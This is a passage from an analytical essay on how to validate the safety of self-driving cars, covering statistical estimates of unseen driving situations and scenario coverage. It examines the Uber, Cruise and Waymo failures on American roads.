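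A second experiment would test whether the simulator stays accurate when the driving software changes. Researchers would validate the simulator with one version of the software, stop adjusting it, and then use it to predict how people will respond to a clearly different version, such as one that merges into shorter gaps. Volunteers would then drive the other cars on a closed track without knowing which version they were meeting. For manoeuvres too dangerous to stage, they could use driving simulators instead. Researchers could repeat this with versions that differ more and more from the first to find out how large a change requires new validation.

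Companies with large fleets could run a cheaper form of this experiment at every update. Suppose the simulator predicts that the driver behind will brake hard in 4 of every 1,000 merges with the new software, or 200 times in a supervised trial of 50,000 merges. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 30. If the company recorded 260, its model of other drivers would be wrong for the new software, even if it had been right for the old. If predictions like this held through many updates, developers would have good reason to trust the simulator for changes of similar size. Neither experiment could rule out the one-in-100-million action that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, because nobody could run enough trials to observe it.

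## How much lies outside any list of requirements or scenarios?

Developers cannot list the situations they have failed to think of, but they can estimate how often their cars will meet one. Suppose a company has sorted 10,000 encounters on the road into types, and 40 of the types occur only once in the log. The chance that the next encounter is of a type not yet in the log is then about

40/10,000 = 0.4%.

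This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If we draw one encounter at random from the log, its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if that type occurred just once, which is true of 40 encounters in 10,000. The next encounter on the road has almost the same chance of being a type missing from the 10,000 before it. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity being estimated the "missing" probability mass, the combined probability of everything not in the sample.

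At this rate, a fleet would at first have about 400 novel encounters per 100,000. The rate falls as the company adds new types to its list, but stays at about 400 if the company doesn't update it. The estimate measures how incomplete the list is, not how dangerous the car is, because most of these encounters may be harmless. For example, a car that has never encountered a carnival float can still treat it as a slow vehicle.

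### How certain the estimate is

Chance can make the estimate too low. For t encounters with f types seen once, a standard upper limit is

f/t + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/t),

where δ is the accepted probability of being wrong. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use it as a point of comparison. In the example, with δ at 5%, the limit is 5.5%, nearly 14 times the estimate. It is so cautious because it has to hold however common or rare the individual types are. The second term would not fall to 0.4% until the company had logged about 1.6 million encounters.

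The company can get a narrower estimate by freezing its list after the first 10,000 encounters and checking it against 10,000 new ones. If 40 of the new encounters fit no type on the list, the true share of encounters that the list misses is between 0.29% and 0.54%, with 95% confidence. The company must choose the number of new encounters in advance, because if it checks the result every week and stops at the first good figure, it will sometimes stop because of luck.

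Li and colleagues offer a way to check continually without this error. They count only new kinds of failure, and for each possible rate u they imagine a gambler who bets that such failures are rarer than u. Every test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(u − x),

where x is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If new failures are at least as common as u, the gambler cannot expect to gain and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. If the gambler does reach it, the developer can rule out u with 95% confidence, however often anyone has looked at the results. With u at 1% and λ at 1, this takes 302 tests without a new failure. A single new failure would cost this gambler 99% of the money, so the full method averages over bets of different sizes and starting times.

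When applied to records of AI coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than the standard formula. It requires a mix of tasks that stays fixed or differs from later use in a known way. When a robotaxi fleet expands from city streets to freeways, the mix changes, and the fleet's experience in the city is weak evidence of how much it has yet to encounter on freeways.

### What counts as a type

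All these figures depend on how finely the company divides encounters into types. The same 10,000 encounters with pedestrians could give very different answers, as in this invented example:

| What defines a type | Types in the log | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person crosses at a crosswalk | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Also the light, the road layout and what the person carries or pushes | 600 | 40 | 0.4% |
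| Also walking speed, clothing and nearby vehicles | 6,500 | 4,800 | 48% |
| Every detail | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect on data from body-worn motion sensors. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 types by activity, then 44 by activity and sensor tilt, then 78 by activity, tilt and how vigorous the movement was. The average number of recordings per type fell from about 110 to 20, and the share of the data in poorly represented types rose. A developer can therefore lower this share by choosing broader types.

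For safety, it makes sense to put two encounters in the same type only if evidence about one also applies to the other. Li and colleagues similarly suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing repairs would not deal with it. This ties the definition to something that matters, but a developer may not find out how much a repair covers until the car fails again.

The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent. If seven cars pass the same unusual road closure in one night, the log contains seven encounters of that type. The type no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls, even though the fleet has met only one such closure. The company should therefore count the closure once, however many cars pass it.

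### Coverage arguments and the limits of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous, and developers try to shrink the unknown, hazardous group. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) explains that, under the standard, developers need statistical testing to show that unknown scenarios pose little risk. Counting newly found scenarios is not enough, because a company could find 1,000 harmless ones and remove almost no risk.

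Several recent proposals are meant to support a coverage claim without testing every scenario. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can list every driving situation, and proposes a probabilistic model of the ODD as the basis for tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a minimum set of scenarios that includes the limits of each continuous factor and every combination of values for any two or three influential factors. For 15 factors with ten values each, covering all pairs takes at least 100 runs and covering all triples at least 1,000, compared with 10¹⁵ for all full combinations. The paper also links each scenario to the malfunctions it tests, so an auditor can follow the argument.

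A set that covers all triples would include a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk only if someone had listed "pushing a bicycle" and "away from a crosswalk" as possible values. Because an ODD specification may not capture every scenario, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to propose rare situations at the limits of the ODD. Such a tool may well produce situations that engineers forgot, but a long list of them is not evidence that few others remain.

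Coverage figures from different companies are hard to compare. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found researchers define "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently. Two companies could both report 95% coverage after testing very different things.

High coverage is a poor reason to rely on scenarios alone. Scenario writers may overlook the same things as specification writers, such as jaywalkers. Developers also adjust the car until it passes, so its results on those scenarios no longer fairly represent how it will handle new ones.

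Adding each new discovery to the list may not solve the problem either. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if the triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from many very rare events, finding enough of them may be too expensive. Suppose rare hazards make up 0.1% of encounters. If there are ten kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 encounters, a fleet will almost certainly meet all of them within 100,000 encounters. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million encounters, the same fleet will meet only about 100 of them. Fixing all 100 would reduce the share of hazardous encounters only from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

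Nobody has published the data needed to tell which of these two cases is closer to city driving, but four failures on American roads give some idea of what developers have left out so far.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The safety goal in Tempe was to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and the sensors did much of what that required. The radar detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her until the impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, according to the NTSB. But its interpretation of what it was tracking kept changing:

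| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
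| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the design rules behind this sequence. When an object's label changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. The system treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. So although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the system repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving in the direction of traffic.

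The system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and only from their observed speed.

A second set of rules governed emergencies. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. If it could no longer prevent the collision by then, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

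Uber knew that people sometimes crossed the road away from crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to expect them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and test operators reported that they occasionally met such people. Uber had trained the operators to handle them. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor.

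We can only infer which approach would have caught the fault. Refinement had a good chance, because a contract for path prediction would have had to assume that labels stay stable, and the recorded data would quickly have contradicted this. A scenario test was also feasible. After the crash, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom staged one on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, to test the standard Volvo. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of its software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but not that simulation would have found the fault, because the engineers by then knew what to simulate.

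### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, put together a timeline from their reports, shown here in shortened form:

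| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian walks across the robotaxi's lane in a crosswalk. The robotaxi speeds up from about 9 to 22 km/h. |
| −4.8 | The system's predicted paths for her and a Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid any contact. |
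| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h and records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and some functions worked as they should. The system was no longer tracking the woman as a person, but it still braked for an unidentified obstacle. Later it detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped after dragging her about 6 metres. It might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

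The robotaxi had two safety goals, to avoid hitting people and to avoid causing further harm after a collision. The pullover manoeuvre served the second goal by moving the car out of traffic, but the car could begin it without confirming that nobody was underneath. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The system detected her legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

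Experts disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had reason enough to be careful because it had tracked the pedestrian until she was stuck in the next lane with traffic approaching. He adds that the robotaxi accelerated, although California law requires drivers to slow down or take other action to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

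The dragging is much less disputed. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. This admission is especially credible because Cruise paid for the analysis. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

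Whether this crash was an unseen type of scenario depends on how the type is defined. Hardly anyone would have listed a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another, and Cruise employees called the idea of tracking her through it an "insane hypothetical". But a person trapped under a car after a collision is a foreseeable hazard. An engineer who listed the pullover manoeuvre's assumptions would probably have included that nobody is under the car, so refinement seems the most likely of the five views to have exposed the fault. Testers could also have found it by placing a dummy under a stopped car, without imagining how a person might get there. A formal rule on slowing for people in crosswalks might have made the first impact less severe.

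Fleet monitoring depends on honest reporting, which was missing here. Koopman found that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging. The company disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report and recalled 950 vehicles at the same time.

### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo robotaxi drove around such a bus in September 2025 and that federal authorities opened an investigation. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after multiple such incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

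Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September incident an "edge case". That description is doubtful, because *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* defines edge cases as statistical outliers that a system rarely meets in normal operation, and school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) covers a robotaxi that passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. It also quotes Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, who said that self-driving vehicles need to meet a higher standard.

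The safety goal is to protect children who may step out from behind the bus. Traffic law already turns this goal into a precise condition by forbidding drivers to pass while the lights are flashing and the sign is out. Whether a formal check of that rule could have prevented the failure depends on the technical cause, which neither Baron nor CBS News gives. If perception reported the signals and the planner drove on anyway, a separate module that checks the rule could have stopped the car. If perception missed the signals, that module would not have intervened, and only a test with a real or convincingly simulated bus would have exposed the fault.

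Monitoring would also need a suitable indicator. A car can pass many stopped buses without hitting anyone, so crash statistics may reveal the fault only after a child is hurt. A count of illegal passes would reveal it much sooner.

### Waymo and freeway construction closures, 2026

When Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, one of its engineering directors, Pierre Kreitmann, noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reports. Both later caused trouble:

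| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May 2026 | Cars fail to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then pauses freeway rides. |
| June | Waymo recalls all 3,871 of its vehicles. |
| July | Freeway driving resumes after a software update. |
| November 5 | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. |
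| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. |
| November 11 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere. |

The California DMV called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo said that the recent encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. To get the freeway ban lifted, the company has to demonstrate that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). On Interstate 280, several officers had to block a Waymo robotaxi with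 their patrol cars (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026).

The June recall filing, which Freedom Bunker quotes, gives two possible reasons for the earlier incursions. A car could fail to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception failure, or it could enter by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second reason is a conflict between goals, since the car may have been right to avoid the other hazard but wrong to rank that above staying out of the closed lanes. An engineer with a formal ranking of rules could have found this fault by checking which rule takes priority when the two conflict, but the ranking would not have helped with the perception failure.

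By November, Waymo had known about the hazard for months. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall filing described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) concludes that the fixes apparently did not fully solve the problem. The November closure was a familiar type if types are defined broadly, but it may have been a new one under the definition that Li and colleagues suggest, because the earlier repair did not deal with it.

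Waymo, then, probably lacked enough evidence that the repair worked across the full variety of closures, rather than an entry on a list. To show with 95% confidence that repaired cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without an incursion. Seven cars at one closure would count as a single trial. Simulation could supply the variety if simulated cones, signs and lights produce sensor data like that from real ones.

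Monitoring was only partly effective. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and regulators stopped them in California in November, both times because of incursions rather than injuries. Waymo's low overall crash rates could not have revealed the problem. But monitoring found the fault only after the cars had driven into places where people work, and it then failed to keep cars with an inadequate repair off the road. A safety case with a limit on incursions, set before freeway driving resumed in July, would have given Waymo a reason to stop the rides itself before the state intervened.

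### Why these cases are a biased sample

In the table below, the second column follows from what investigators, companies and journalists reported. The last is inference.

| Failure | What people knew beforehand | View most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks | Refinement or scenario tests |
| Cruise, San Francisco | No similar crash reported, but a trapped person was foreseeable | Refinement |
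| Waymo, school buses | Traffic law states the rule | Formal rules if the planner was at fault, scenario tests if perception was |
| Waymo, freeway closures | The company had recalled its fleet for the same problem | Scenarios and simulation to test the repair, monitoring to detect its failure |

In each case, someone knew or could easily have known about at least part of the hazard. The Good-Turing estimate would not have measured this gap, because it applies to types that are missing from the log, and a company can have a hazard in its log for years without writing a requirement for it. Better ways of turning experience into requirements and tests might therefore prevent more failures than searching for exotic scenarios.

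Four cases only weakly support that conclusion, however, because known failures are not a random sample. Suppose engineers find 990 of 1,000 hazards by refining requirements and the other ten lead to crashes. Anyone who studies only the crashes will conclude that refinement found nothing. Failures are also more likely to become public when they kill someone, when a passer-by films them or when they break a well-known rule. A car that handles a novel situation badly on an empty street may leave no record outside the company.

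Hindsight also distorts the last column of the table. The right test is easy to name after a crash, but an engineer at Uber in 2017 would have had to pick it from thousands that seemed equally worthwhile.

Companies could collect better evidence by recording every encounter that fits no existing type, including harmless ones, and noting whether a requirement or scenario already covered it. If they defined the types in advance and let outsiders check a random sample, the records would indicate how often cars meet something new and how often companies had already seen a hazard and done nothing about it.
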